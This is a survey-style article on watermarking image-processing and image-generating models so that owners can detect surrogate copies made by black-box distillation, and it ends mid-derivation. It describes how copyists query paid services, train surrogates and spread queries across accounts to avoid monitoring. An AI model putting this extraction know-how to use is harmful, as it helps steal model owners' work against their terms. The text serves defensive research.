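# Hidden image watermarks as a defence against copying image models, and the attacks on them

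## Copying an image model from its outputs, and hiding one image inside another

A hidden image watermark is a picture, often a company's logo, that the owner of an image-processing model conceals in every image the model produces, so that copies of the model can be detected. Companies commonly keep such a model on their own servers and sell access to it over the internet. A customer uploads a picture and receives an altered one. A customer who saves enough of these pairs can train a second model to do the same job. If every altered picture contains the same hidden watermark, the second model can learn to add the watermark too, and the owner can then look for it in the second model's images. Researchers call the original the target model and the copy a surrogate model.

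### Models that turn one image into another

An image-to-image model takes a picture and returns a picture. Some colour old photographs, some enlarge small ones, and some turn selfies into cartoons. The watermarking experiments mostly use two other tasks. Deraining removes rain streaks from a photograph, and "deboning" removes the ribs from a chest X-ray so that they no longer cover the lungs.

Training such a model usually takes matched pairs, for instance a rainy photograph and the same scene, pixel for pixel, without the rain. Photographing both is difficult, so researchers create one image of each pair artificially. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Model Intellectual Property Protection via Deep Watermarking*, added synthetic rain to 6,100 ordinary photographs from a public collection. For the X-rays, they ran a rib-suppression algorithm over 6,100 images from an open medical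 dataset. They argue that image-processing models deserve protection even more than classifiers do, because the answer has to be right at every pixel, and drawing the lung behind a rib is much harder than labelling a photograph "cat".

Most of these models are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of learned weights across an image, so each computed value depends on a small neighbourhood of the layer below. U-Net, a convolutional design common in this literature, shrinks the image to a coarse summary and then enlarges it again. Its skip connections carry fine detail straight from the shrinking half to the enlarging half, which helps when the output should look much like the input.

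Many image-to-image models also owe their sharpness to a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two networks against each other. The generator $G$ makes images; the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a given image is real. In the basic version $G$ starts from random noise $z$, and training solves

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

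The discriminator raises this quantity by scoring real images $x$ near 1 and generated ones near 0. The generator lowers it by making images that the discriminator scores as real. In an image-to-image GAN, the generator takes an image as input.

### Copying a model by querying it

Knowledge distillation began as a developer's own tool. As *Securing AI Systems* (2025) explains, developers use it to make a small "student" model that mimics a large "teacher". The same procedure works on somebody else's teacher. The attacker then sees only what goes in and what comes out, hence the name black-box distillation (also "model extraction" or "surrogate attack"). It has three steps:

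1. The attacker gathers input images of the right sort, such as rainy photographs from a public dataset.
2. The attacker sends each image $x$ to the service and saves the returned image $T(x)$, where $T$ is the target model.
3. The attacker trains a surrogate $S$ on the saved pairs, treating the service's outputs as the correct answers:

$$\min_S \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\; d\big(S(x), T(x)\big).$$

Here $d$ is a distance between images, such as the average squared difference between pixels. The attacker doesn't need the target's weights, its architecture, or any real rain-free photographs.

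*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the formal study of such attacks to a 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, who copied linear models, decision trees and small neural networks with a moderate number of queries. Later attacks copied image classifiers. Many classification services return a score for every class. *Caliber* (2026) notes that the full list of scores shows which classes resemble one another, so a surrogate learns from far fewer queries than it would from labels alone.

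The first extraction attack on image-to-image models came later, in *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal* (Szyller, Duddu and colleagues, 2021). It copied one model that turns selfies into anime characters, one that gives photographs the look of a Monet, and one that enlarges images. For the two style tasks, 125 people judged the results, and their judgements of the originals and the copies were equivalent within a margin of 0.3 standard deviations. The attack exploits the fact that each query to the service gives the copyist a matched pair of input and output images. The owner of a style model often has no such pairs, because no photograph exists of the scene Monet painted, and so has to train by a harder, unpaired method.

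Choosing useful queries is harder when copying an image model than when copying a classifier. An attacker on a classifier can find the boundaries between classes by watching the label or scores change, and use them to choose the next query. Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Model Extraction Attacks in GAN-Based Image Translation via Domain Shift Mitigation*, point out that nobody knows which output images reveal most about an image-to-image model. They therefore changed the training instead of the queries, penalising mismatches in fine detail and steering the surrogate away from solutions that fit only the attacker's own images. A few commercial services proved extremely vulnerable. According to the paper, such services charged between $0.0064 and $0.09 per image, compared with at most $0.0015 for classification. Zhang and colleagues trained their surrogates on 6,000 deraining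 pairs, and that many queries would cost between about $38 and $540 at those prices.

Services that generate images from written prompts face the same threat. The attacker collects prompts and images and then, in the version *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes, fine-tunes a freely available model on them. Wang, Li and colleagues report in *RAPID* (2026) that OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and Stability AI all forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. These bans are hard to enforce because an attacker's queries look like a customer's. A provider can monitor traffic for suspicious patterns, but an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts or mix them with ordinary requests. A watermark does not prevent copying and helps only once the owner has found a suspect model. Wang and colleagues also say it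 is uncertain whether traces of a watermark remain detectable after distillation.

### Where to put a model's watermark

An owner can mark a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Uchida and colleagues did this in 2017 by adding a term to the training objective that pushes the weights towards a chosen pattern. To check a suspect model, the owner must read its weights, which a rival company is unlikely to hand over. Even with access to the weights, the check would fail against distillation, because the attacker trained the surrogate's weights separately.

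The owner can instead mark the model's behaviour on a few secret inputs, called triggers. The owner trains the model to give each trigger a prearranged answer that no independently trained model would give, and later sends the triggers to the suspect model to see whether it gives the same answers. The literature calls this a "black-box watermark" because the check needs only queries. The term is unrelated to black-box distillation. Triggers suit classifiers well because a bare label such as "cat" has no room for a hidden signal, so the signal has to lie in which input gets which label. If the suspect model repeatedly makes the same bizarre mistakes as the owner's model, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

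Distillation also tends to weaken trigger-based watermarks. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, explain that the attacker's queries usually do not include the triggers, so the surrogate never sees the prearranged answers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTracer*, tried to solve this by building triggers from ordinary images. They choose four classes that together cover the range of the training data, shrink one picture from each, and tile the four into a single image. The prearranged answer is the class that an unmarked model is least likely to predict for such collages. A surrogate that learns the ordinary classes from the marked model tends to learn the collage rule as well.

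In their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, copies made by one common attack gave the prearranged answer to 98.75% of the triggers when the service returned full scores, and to 74.70% when it returned only labels. For an older scheme that uses abstract paintings as triggers, the figures were 43.78% and 25.18%. Unmarked models scored 0%, and the threshold for claiming ownership was 20%. The worst result was 31.5%, on a set of a hundred classes, from a copy that had little value because it got only 14% of ordinary pictures right.

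When a model outputs images, its owner has the simpler option of putting the mark in every ordinary output. An, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder Gradient Shields*, call this a box-free watermark, because the check needs only images that the suspect model has produced, not its weights or any special input. They explain the difference between label and image outputs in terms of entropy, roughly the amount of information an output can carry. A label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels takes up about 1.57 million bits, and the eye does not notice small changes to most of them. An embedder network uses such changes to hide the mark, and an extractor network reads it back, returning a blank image when there is no mark. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Model Watermarking for Image Processing Networks*, built the first such system for image-processing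 models, using neural networks that hide one picture inside another.

### Hiding a whole picture

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. The classical method for digital images rewrites the least significant bits of each pixel, which change its brightness by a barely visible amount, and it suits short messages. In *Hiding Images in Plain Sight*, Baluja (2017) set out to hide a full-size colour picture inside another of the same size, allowing some loss of quality in both. This is called deep steganography. The picture in which the other is hidden is the cover image, and the result, which should look just like the cover, is the marked image (Baluja calls it the "container").

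Baluja's system has three convolutional networks. A preparation network turns the secret picture into features, such as edges, that are easier to store compactly. A hiding network takes those features and the cover and produces the marked image. A reveal network sees only the marked image and reconstructs the secret. All three train together, to minimise

$$L = \lVert c - c' \rVert + \beta \lVert s - s' \rVert,$$

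where $c$ is the cover, $c'$ the marked image, $s$ the secret and $s'$ the recovered secret. The first term keeps the change invisible and adjusts only the preparation and hiding networks. The second keeps the secret readable and adjusts all three, so the hiding network learns to write in a form that its own partner can read. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two.

With $\beta = 1$, the marked image differed from its cover by an average of 3.0 grey levels out of 256 in each colour channel, and the recovered secret differed from the original by 3.2. The crude method of overwriting the four lowest bits of the cover with the four highest bits of the secret gave errors of 5.4 for the cover and 4.0 for the secret. Raising $\beta$ to 1.25 reduced the secret's error slightly, to 2.8, but increased the cover's error to 6.4, more than the crude method's 5.4.

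The amount of information the method conveys is uncertain. Baluja's own estimate works out at between 1 and 4 bits per pixel, which is a large amount. *A Brief Survey on Deep Learning Based Data Hiding* (2021) gives the usual figure of 24 bits per pixel, against less than 0.5 for HUGO, a well-regarded classical scheme. However, 24 is the raw size of the secret picture (three channels of eight bits), and the picture comes back damaged.

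Baluja also found that the networks spread the secret across the whole marked image. Flipping any single bit position in one of its colour channels disturbed all three channels of the recovered secret. StegExpose, a public tool that searches for tampering with the lowest bits, did little better than guessing. Networks trained specifically on clean and marked images told the two apart 90 to 95% of the time. Someone who has the original cover can subtract it from the marked image, brighten the difference twentyfold and sometimes see features of the secret. Baluja did not intend the method for files that undergo lossy compression such as JPEG, which discards fine detail that can carry a faint signal.

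### Hiding a few bits that survive damage

A watermark has to survive more damage than a secret message, because someone who wants to remove it can crop, blur or compress the image. *HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) includes such damage in the training. Its encoder hides a string of bits in a cover image, and its decoder reads the string back. Between the two, a noise layer with no learned parameters damages the marked image. It can blur the image, crop it, or replace some of the marked pixels with the original ones. The encoder and decoder must therefore learn a code that survives these changes.

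A discriminator, borrowed from GANs, tries to tell marked images from clean ones, and the encoder trains to fool it. The full objective adds up three errors: the difference between the message sent and the message read, the difference between the cover and the marked image, and the encoder's failures to fool the discriminator. Without the third term, the version trained on all kinds of damage left visible blemishes in its images, which disappeared when the term was included.

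Training a network requires gradients, which measure how a small change in one number affects the result, and the rounding step in JPEG compression has no useful gradient. Training therefore used a smooth imitation of JPEG that zeroes out much of the fine detail. Under real JPEG compression, a model trained without any noise read 50% of the bits correctly, no better than random guessing, while a model trained on the imitation read 85%.

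The trade-off is lower capacity. These experiments hid 30 bits in a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, about 0.002 bits per pixel, which is enough for a serial number but far too little for a logo. A mark that survives JPEG compression also may not survive distillation, and HiDDeN's marks fare badly under it.

### Measuring invisibility and recovery

Two measures recur for how closely a marked image matches its cover. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels:

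$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\mathrm{MAX}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}}.$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 in an 8-bit image, and the unit is the decibel (dB). At 40 dB the fraction equals 100, so the root-mean-square error is $255/100 = 2.55$ grey levels. Every further 20 dB divides the error by ten. The marked images of Zhang and colleagues (2021) scored between 40 and 47 dB, meaning errors of roughly 2.5 down to 1.1 grey levels. HiDDeN scored lower when its watermark was made more robust. Its noise-free model reached 44.6 dB in the brightness channel, while one of its JPEG-resistant models reached only 30.1 dB.

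PSNR takes account of the size of a change and ignores its shape. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows $x$ and $y$ at the same place in the two images:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + c_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average pixel value in a window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical windows score 1, and very dissimilar ones score near 0. Suppose one marked image is three levels brighter than its cover everywhere, while another has random specks of plus or minus three levels. Both have the same PSNR. The uniform brightening preserves the image's pattern, so it lowers SSIM only slightly, through the averages. The specks disrupt the pattern in smooth areas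 such as sky and lower SSIM more there.

For the recovered mark the standard measure is normalised correlation, or NC. With the true mark $w$ and the recovered mark $\hat{w}$ written out as lists of pixel values,

$$\mathrm{NC} = \frac{\langle \hat{w}, w \rangle}{\lVert \hat{w} \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. For a true mark of four pixels, $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, and a recovered mark of $(0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0)$, the numerator is $0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7$. The lengths are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$ and $\sqrt{1.46} \approx 1.208$, so NC is about 0.995. Zhang and colleagues count a mark as recovered when NC exceeds 0.95, and report the share of test images that pass as the extraction success rate.

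A high NC can be misleading. The formula doesn't subtract the average, and pixel values are never negative, so even unrelated images can score well above zero. A plain white image, $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, scores 0.71 against the mark above. Against a black-and-white logo with 90% white pixels, it would score $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$, just short of a match. An owner whose extractor returns white for unmarked images should therefore pick a logo with plenty of black.

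## Networks that embed a watermark in every output and read it back

Baluja's networks can hide any picture in any other. The owner of an image model has a narrower task, because every output carries the same logo. But the owner also needs an extractor that returns a blank image when there is no watermark, which Baluja's reveal network does not provide. Zhang and colleagues designed their 2020 system around this requirement and extended it in 2021.

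The method started from a cruder idea, which was to stamp a visible logo on every output of a service. A surrogate model trained on those outputs would learn to draw the logo too. But the logo would spoil the images, and an attacker could edit it out before training on them. Hiding the logo avoids both problems.

### From the target model to the extractor

The system has four steps:

1. A customer sends an image $a$, such as a rainy photograph, and the target model $M$ turns it into $b$, the same scene without rain.
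2. The embedder $H$ takes $b$ and the watermark image $\delta$ and produces the marked image $b'$, which should look identical to $b$.
3. The service sends $b'$ to the customer and keeps $b$ private.
4. If the owner later finds a suspect image, the extractor $R$ turns it into either the watermark $\delta$ or a blank image $\delta_0$.

*Box-Free Model Watermarks Are Prone to Black-Box Removal Attacks* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2024) describes the embedder's input as $b$ and $\delta$ stacked like extra colour channels, so the network receives the corresponding pixels of both together.

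The embedder works only on finished images, so the owner doesn't have to retrain the target model or even use a neural network. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same embedder could mark the output of a conventional algorithm, or the answer images in a valuable dataset. But the embedder is separate from the target model, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) object in *Watermarking Neural Networks with Watermarked Images* that it gives no protection once somebody has stolen the model itself, since the thief can run the model without it. Zhang and colleagues assume that the owner keeps the model on a server and encrypts it, which leaves distillation as the main threat.

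The embedder is a U-Net, because its output should be almost the same as its input. The extractor must produce a logo that looks nothing like its input, and Zhang and colleagues found that CEILNet worked much better for this. CEILNet, which other researchers had designed to remove reflections from photographs, has three convolutional layers, then nine residual blocks, then three more layers that build the output image. A residual block adds its result to its input, so it has to learn only a correction. Several kinds of image-to-image network worked well in the other parts of the system.

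A fourth network, the discriminator, is used only in training. It is a PatchGAN, which scores small patches of an image separately rather than the image as a whole, so it is suited to finding faint traces in the texture.

### What each part of the training prevents

The embedder and extractor train together on the sum of an embedding loss and an extracting loss. The embedding loss keeps the mark invisible:

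$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{emb}} = \lambda_1 \frac{1}{N}\lVert b' - b \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \frac{1}{N_f}\lVert V(b') - V(b) \rVert^2 + \lambda_3\, \ell_{\mathrm{adv}}.$$

The first term is the average squared difference over the $N$ pixel values. It prevents large changes, but weights a change in a smooth sky the same as an equal change in a leafy tree, where nobody would notice it.

The second term is a perceptual loss. $V$ stands for $N_f$ features from an early layer of VGG, a network pretrained to classify photographs. Such layers respond to edges and textures, so the term penalizes an embedder for disturbing them even when each pixel changes only slightly.

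The third term, $\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}$, is the GAN objective, with unmarked outputs $b$ as the real images and marked outputs $b'$ as the generated ones. It discourages the embedder from leaving a regular trace that another network could learn to recognise, though the embedder only has to fool the discriminator it is trained against. Its weight is 0.01, while every other weight in the system is 1.

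The extracting loss also has three parts. Leaving out the division by the number of pixels, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ext}} = \lambda_4 \lVert R(b') - \delta \rVert^2 + \lambda_5 \big( \lVert R(a) - \delta_0 \rVert^2 + \lVert R(b) - \delta_0 \rVert^2 \big) + \lambda_6 \lVert R(b'_1) - R(b'_2) \rVert^2.$$

The watermark term trains the extractor to return the logo from a marked image, and the clean term trains it to return a blank from an unmarked one. Without the clean term, the extractor could reduce the watermark term to zero by ignoring its input and always returning the logo, because $\delta$ never changes. Zhang and colleagues found that extractors trained only on marked images easily learned to do this. In Baluja's training, the secret changed from image to image, so the reveal network had to find it in the pixels.

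The clean term covers both the customer's inputs $a$ and the target model's unmarked outputs $b$. The outputs are the harder test, because $b$ differs from $b'$ only in the mark. When Zhang and colleagues removed the clean term, the extractor produced a spurious watermark from every kind of unmarked image, and those from $b$ had a high NC with the true logo. This would make the extractor worthless as evidence, because a competitor who had honestly built a good deraining model would also produce clean photographs much like $b$ and would be falsely accused.

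The third part, the consistency term, compares the extractor's results on two different marked images. An extractor that always returned exactly $\delta$ would satisfy it automatically, but real extractors make errors. If the result for marked image $i$ is $R(b'_i) = \delta + e_i$, the watermark term penalises the whole error $e_i$. In the consistency term, $\delta$ and any error that all images share cancel, leaving $\lVert e_1 - e_2 \rVert^2$. The term therefore further penalises errors that depend on which picture carries the mark. Without it, the extractor recovered only a very weak watermark from a surrogate's images, or none at all.

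Zhang and colleagues present both experiments through example images and give no failure rates, so the size of the effects is unclear. An and colleagues treat the perceptual term, the consistency term and the discriminator as optional improvements. Their experiments do not contradict the finding about consistency, because they test removing marks from the service's images, where marks are easier to extract than from a surrogate's images.

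Even with all six terms, the extractor seldom recovers the watermark from images produced by a copy of the model until the owner also fine-tunes the extractor on the outputs of a surrogate model made for that purpose.

### Image quality and capacity

In the 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues hid the logo of the IEEE, an engineering association, in chest X-rays with the ribs digitally removed, and a colour picture of a flower in photographs with the rain digitally removed. The marked X-rays scored 47.29 dB against their unmarked versions and the photographs 41.21 dB, which correspond to typical errors of 1.1 and 2.2 grey levels. The NC of the recovered marks was 0.9999.

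The 2020 version had reached 47.89 dB on X-rays and 39.98 dB on photographs, with an SSIM of 0.99 for both, and the extractor recovered the mark from every test image. The X-rays carried the logo of the AAAI, an artificial intelligence society, while the photographs carried the flower. Both the task and the mark differed, so either could explain the 8 dB gap. A colourful flower has more detail to hide than a logo, but X-rays and street scenes are also very different images to hide a mark in.

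For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tried a classical watermark of 64 bits. For each bit, the classical method adds one of two faint patterns to a block of pixels:

$$I' = \begin{cases} I + \alpha C_0 & \text{if the bit is } 0 \\ I + \alpha C_1 & \text{if the bit is } 1, \end{cases}$$

where $I$ is the original block, $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the patterns and $\alpha$ is their strength. To read the bit, the extractor measures which pattern the block resembles. Spreading one bit over many pixels lets it survive some damage, but it uses up the space, and such methods usually carry tens of bits. A colour logo is many thousands of times larger as a raw file.

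That comparison makes the deep method look better than it is. The extractor trains on a single logo and can store the logo's appearance in its weights, in which case the marked image has to convey only one bit, whether a watermark is present. A 64-bit message that varies from image to image has to be encoded in the pixels. The logo's advantage is that a judge can recognise it without a table of codes.

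### Several marks in one embedder, and models that mark their own outputs

An owner with several models, or several releases of one model, may want a different watermark for each. The basic design requires training a new embedder and extractor for each watermark. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues instead trained one pair of networks to handle several marks. Image quality fell to 41.87 dB, from 47.76 dB with the IEEE logo alone (47.29 dB in their main results). The typical error roughly doubled, from 1.0 to 2.1 grey levels. Part of the drop in quality probably comes from losing the shortcut just described, because the marked image now has to show which mark it carries as well as whether it carries one.

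The owner can also train the target model to mark its own outputs, so that there is no separate embedder to run or for a thief to detach. In the first attempt, Zhang and colleagues trained the embedder to remove the ribs from the original X-ray and hide the logo at the same time. Its output scored 24.49 dB, compared with 25.81 dB for a model that only removed ribs. The gap was much smaller in the 2021 version, where the self-marking model scored 32.13 dB and the unmarked one 32.49 dB.

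These scores are lower than the earlier ones because they measure the distance from the correct answer, which includes the model's mistakes at its main task. The important figure is the difference within each pair. A drop of 1.32 dB means the typical error grew by 16%, and a drop of 0.36 dB means it grew by 4%.

*Decoder Gradient Shield* (2025) distinguishes three training methods. The owner can use a separate embedder, train the protected model and the extractor jointly, or train the extractor first, freeze it, and then fine-tune the protected model until the extractor can read the watermark in its outputs. The third method has become important for diffusion models.

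### Requiring a secret key

Wu and colleagues trained the network to do its task and embed the watermark jointly from the start. They wanted to guard against a thief who takes a whole network and sells access to it, so the watermark had to be inseparable from the network's ordinary work. The image model learns from its task loss and a watermark loss, weighted equally, while the extractor learns only from the watermark loss.

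Their extractor needs a secret key as well as an image. It consists of three small convolutional networks:

- One network processes the suspect image. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels it produces 196,608 numbers, which the system rearranges into 48 layers of 64 by 64.
- Another network processes the key. The key is a 64-by-64 grid of zeros and ones in which every block of 4 by 4 cells has the same value, so it contains 256 independent bits. This network also produces 48 layers.
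- The last network takes all 96 layers and produces the watermark, a picture of 64 by 64 pixels.

The watermark loss has one part for each situation the extractor must handle:

$$\mathcal{L}_w = \lVert E(G(x), k) - w \rVert + 0.5\, \lVert E(y, k) - w_0 \rVert + 0.5\, \lVert E(G(x), k') - w_0 \rVert,$$

where $G$ is the image model, $E$ the extractor, $k$ the correct key, $k'$ a wrong key, $y$ an unmarked image, $w$ the watermark and $w_0$ an all-zero picture. The first part requires the watermark from a marked image and the right key. The second does the work of Zhang and colleagues' clean term. The third requires a blank when the image is marked but the key is wrong.

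Wu and colleagues trained the extractor with wrong keys that differed from the right one in no more than eight bits. A random 256-bit key would typically differ in about 128, so training concentrated on near misses, which are the hardest to distinguish from the right key. The key is meant to protect the owner if somebody steals the extractor, which should reveal nothing without it. The key also affects what an attacker trying to remove a mark can learn from the extractor's outputs.

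The method worked on five tasks, with training sets of 380 to 180,000 images. To illustrate quality, Wu and colleagues compare a marked network's output with an unmarked network's, using one example per task. With a QR code as the watermark, SSIM was 0.975 for colouring photographs, 0.965 for enlarging them, 0.896 for colouring drawings, 0.886 for image editing and 0.809 for semantic segmentation, which paints each region of a picture according to what it contains. With a colour picture as the watermark, the SSIM for segmentation fell to 0.718. Segmentation maps consist largely of flat areas of colour, which probably leave little texture to hide a mark in.

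These scores are well below the 0.99 of Zhang and colleagues' separate embedder, but the two are not directly comparable because Zhang and colleagues compared a single image before and after marking, while Wu and colleagues compared the outputs of two networks. Two colouring networks might choose different shades for the same dress even if neither had a watermark.

*NWaaS* (An, Ren and colleagues, 2025) also uses a secret key but leaves the protected model unchanged. Its method, ShadowMark, trains two small networks outside the model. The first turns the key into an input of the same shape as a customer's query. The owner runs this input through the model, and the second network reads the watermark from the result. Customers' ordinary images contain no mark, so they lose no quality. The owner can train the two networks without the model's original training data.

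However, the owner can no longer check an image found on the internet and, as with a trigger, has to send a special input to the suspect model. An and colleagues tested the method against distillation, including experiments on Stable Diffusion, a widely used model that makes images from written descriptions. They verified the mark in 10 of 12 surrogates. Those surrogates had never trained on a marked image, so the check depended on each surrogate responding to the encoded key much as the original did.

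### Marking a generator through its training images

Some image models, such as a GAN that generates faces, start from random noise instead of an input image. An owner who releases such a model's weights cannot control what users do with it. Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, therefore put the watermark in the training images. They trained an encoder to hide 100 bits in an image and a decoder to read them. They then used the encoder to hide the same 100 bits in every training image and trained the generator in the usual way. The decoder could read those bits in the generated images.

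Bits have an advantage over logos because the owner can calculate the probability of a chance match. If the decoder returns random bits for an unmarked image, the probability that at least $k$ of the 100 agree with the owner's is

$$\Pr(X \geq k) = \sum_{i=k}^{100} \binom{100}{i} 0.5^{100}.$$

Yu and colleagues set the threshold at 75 matching bits, for which this probability is about one in 3.6 million. They checked the assumption about random bits on 4,000 real and 4,000 generated images for each model, and the method classified all of them correctly.

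The decoder read at least 98% of the bits correctly across a range of GANs, except for one older model trained on pictures of bedrooms, where it read 93%. Image quality changed little. Yu and colleagues measured it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. The largest increase was from 45.22 to 48.97, and one marked model scored slightly better than its unmarked version.

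Two alternatives failed. Yu and colleagues trained one GAN on unmarked pictures and added a penalty whenever the decoder could not read the bits in its output. The decoder then read 93% of the bits, but the FID rose from 14.09 to 60.28. They attribute this to the extra objective interfering with the adversarial training of the generator and discriminator. Joint training is less disruptive in an image-to-image model, perhaps because each input has a correct answer that keeps the output stable. The other alternative was to mark the training images with two classical tools that hide data in JPEG files. These marks did not transfer to the generator, and the decoder read 51% and 53% of the bits, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

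Yu and colleagues wanted to trace deepfakes to the model that made them. They tested the mark against blurring, cropping and compression of the images and against changes to the generator's weights, but not against training a second model on the generator's images. However, each of their generators was itself a new model trained on marked images, as a copyist's model would be.

### Diffusion models

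Diffusion models have since replaced GANs as the leading image generators. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each of several dozen steps until a picture remains. Most current ones, including Stable Diffusion, are latent diffusion models. They perform these steps on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and then use a decoder to expand it to full size.

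Owners can place a mark at several points in this process. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that researchers extended the marking of training images from GANs to diffusion models, whose output also carried the mark. Stable Signature (2023) keeps HiDDeN's extractor frozen and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion's decoder until every image it produces contains the owner's bits. Tree-Ring, from the same year, places a ring-shaped pattern in the frequencies of the starting noise. To check an image, the owner runs the diffusion process backwards and looks for the pattern in the reconstructed noise.

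*Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) trains the mark into either the diffusion model or the decoder. When the diffusion model carries the mark, the mark grows clearer as the image emerges from the noise, and using the marked model for only the last few steps still leaves a readable message. However, fine-tuning that model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, may remove the mark. In this paper, "distillation" means owners teaching their own model to produce the mark, not a copying attack.

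Most of this work aims at tracing images. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, has increased demand for ways to tell synthetic pictures from real ones. A mark used for tracing has to survive cropping and compression. To expose a copied model, the mark also has to carry over into the output of a model trained on marked images, a property researchers call radioactivity.

Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* by generating images with a marked model, training a second model on them, and looking for the mark in the second model's images. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of unmarked images, so a detection rate of 1% is no better than chance. The table combines their results with those for the method in *SERUM* (Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2026), which were measured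 at the same false-alarm rate.

| Mark | First model | Second model | Detected in first model's images | Detected in second model's images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked training images | Pixel diffusion | Pixel diffusion | 82.5% | 82.2% | Meintz and colleagues |
| Tree-Ring | Latent diffusion | Pixel diffusion | 100% | 80.4% | Meintz and colleagues |
| Tree-Ring | Latent diffusion | Latent diffusion | 100% | 1% | Meintz and colleagues |
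| Stable Signature | Latent diffusion | Latent diffusion | 100% | 1% | Meintz and colleagues |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, LoRA | 100% | 52.3% | Kociszewski and colleagues |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, all weights | 100% | 77.1% | Kociszewski and colleagues |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SANA, all weights | 100% | 96.8% | Kociszewski and colleagues |

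The pixel diffusion models, which work on the image itself without compressing it, retained the watermark well but made images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Tree-Ring and Stable Signature watermarks disappeared entirely in going from one latent diffusion model to another, even when Meintz and colleagues trained the second model 800 times on the same marked image.

Meintz and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's first stage, compression, removed marks in the training images by discarding the fine detail that contained them. Tree-Ring and Stable Signature marks survived compression but not training, in which the second model repeatedly adds noise to the compressed images (latents) and learns to remove it.

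SERUM shows that latent diffusion does not destroy every mark. Its owner draws one pattern of random noise $A$ and mixes it into the starting noise $\eta$ of every image:

$$\eta' = \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta + \sqrt{\alpha}\;A.$$

The square roots keep the overall strength of the noise the same. At the usual setting of $\alpha = 0.5$, half of the variation in the starting noise is identical for every image. This slightly changes the shapes and perspective of the finished pictures and raises the average FID from 17.90 to 18.96. Kociszewski and colleagues then train a small network to recognise the pattern's effects in the latent of a finished image.

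That may explain why SERUM's watermark passes into a copy. A second model starts from fresh noise, so reconstructing the starting noise of its images won't reveal the watermark. But it can still reproduce the pattern's effects on finished pictures, which SERUM's detector picks up. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Tree-Ring's detector does reconstruct the starting noise, and its watermark still passed into a pixel diffusion model.

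Even the lower detection rates in the table could support an accusation of copying, because an owner can test many images. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate should flag about one of 100 images from a model that isn't a copy, and about 52 of 100 from the SERUM copy made with LoRA.

Some watermarks are designed for autoregressive image models, which build a picture piece by piece as a language model builds a sentence. Meintz and colleagues propose a method in which the model picks more often from a secret, changing selection of its image pieces, and the detector counts how often those pieces occur. They detected this mark in 29 to 38% of the images from second models of the same design, but only at the chance rate when the second model was of a different type. *BitMark* (2025) reports a mark that carries over to a different type of model. After Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on an autoregressive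 model's marked images, detection fell only from 100% to 96.9%. The paper attributes this to small changes throughout the image, from fine detail to large features, some of which the second model reproduces.

*HMARK* (2025) applies the same principle to protect the owners of pictures rather than models. It hides a multi-bit message in an image's semantic features, meaning its content and composition, and adjusts the hidden message so that it will reappear in the output of a diffusion model trained on the pictures.

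## Why a copied model reproduces the watermark

A surrogate model is trained to match marked images, so reproducing the mark brings its output closer to them. Zhang and colleagues based their 2020 system on this argument and restated it as a theoretical guarantee in a 2021 paper. The guarantee covers less than they suggest, and in their experiments the extractor could rarely read a surrogate's mark until it had been trained on images from another surrogate.

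### The loss argument

Let $b$ be the target model's unmarked output for an input $a$, and suppose the embedder adds the same pattern $\delta$ every time, so that every training target is $b' = b + \delta$. If a model $M$ turns $a$ into $b$ accurately, then a model that outputs $M(a) + \delta$ matches the marked targets equally well:

$$d\big(M(a),\, b\big) \to 0 \;\Leftrightarrow\; d\big(M(a) + \delta,\, b + \delta\big) \to 0.$$

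Such a model needs only one extra connection to add a fixed pattern to the finished image. A surrogate that outputs the clean image $b$ differs from every target by $\delta$.

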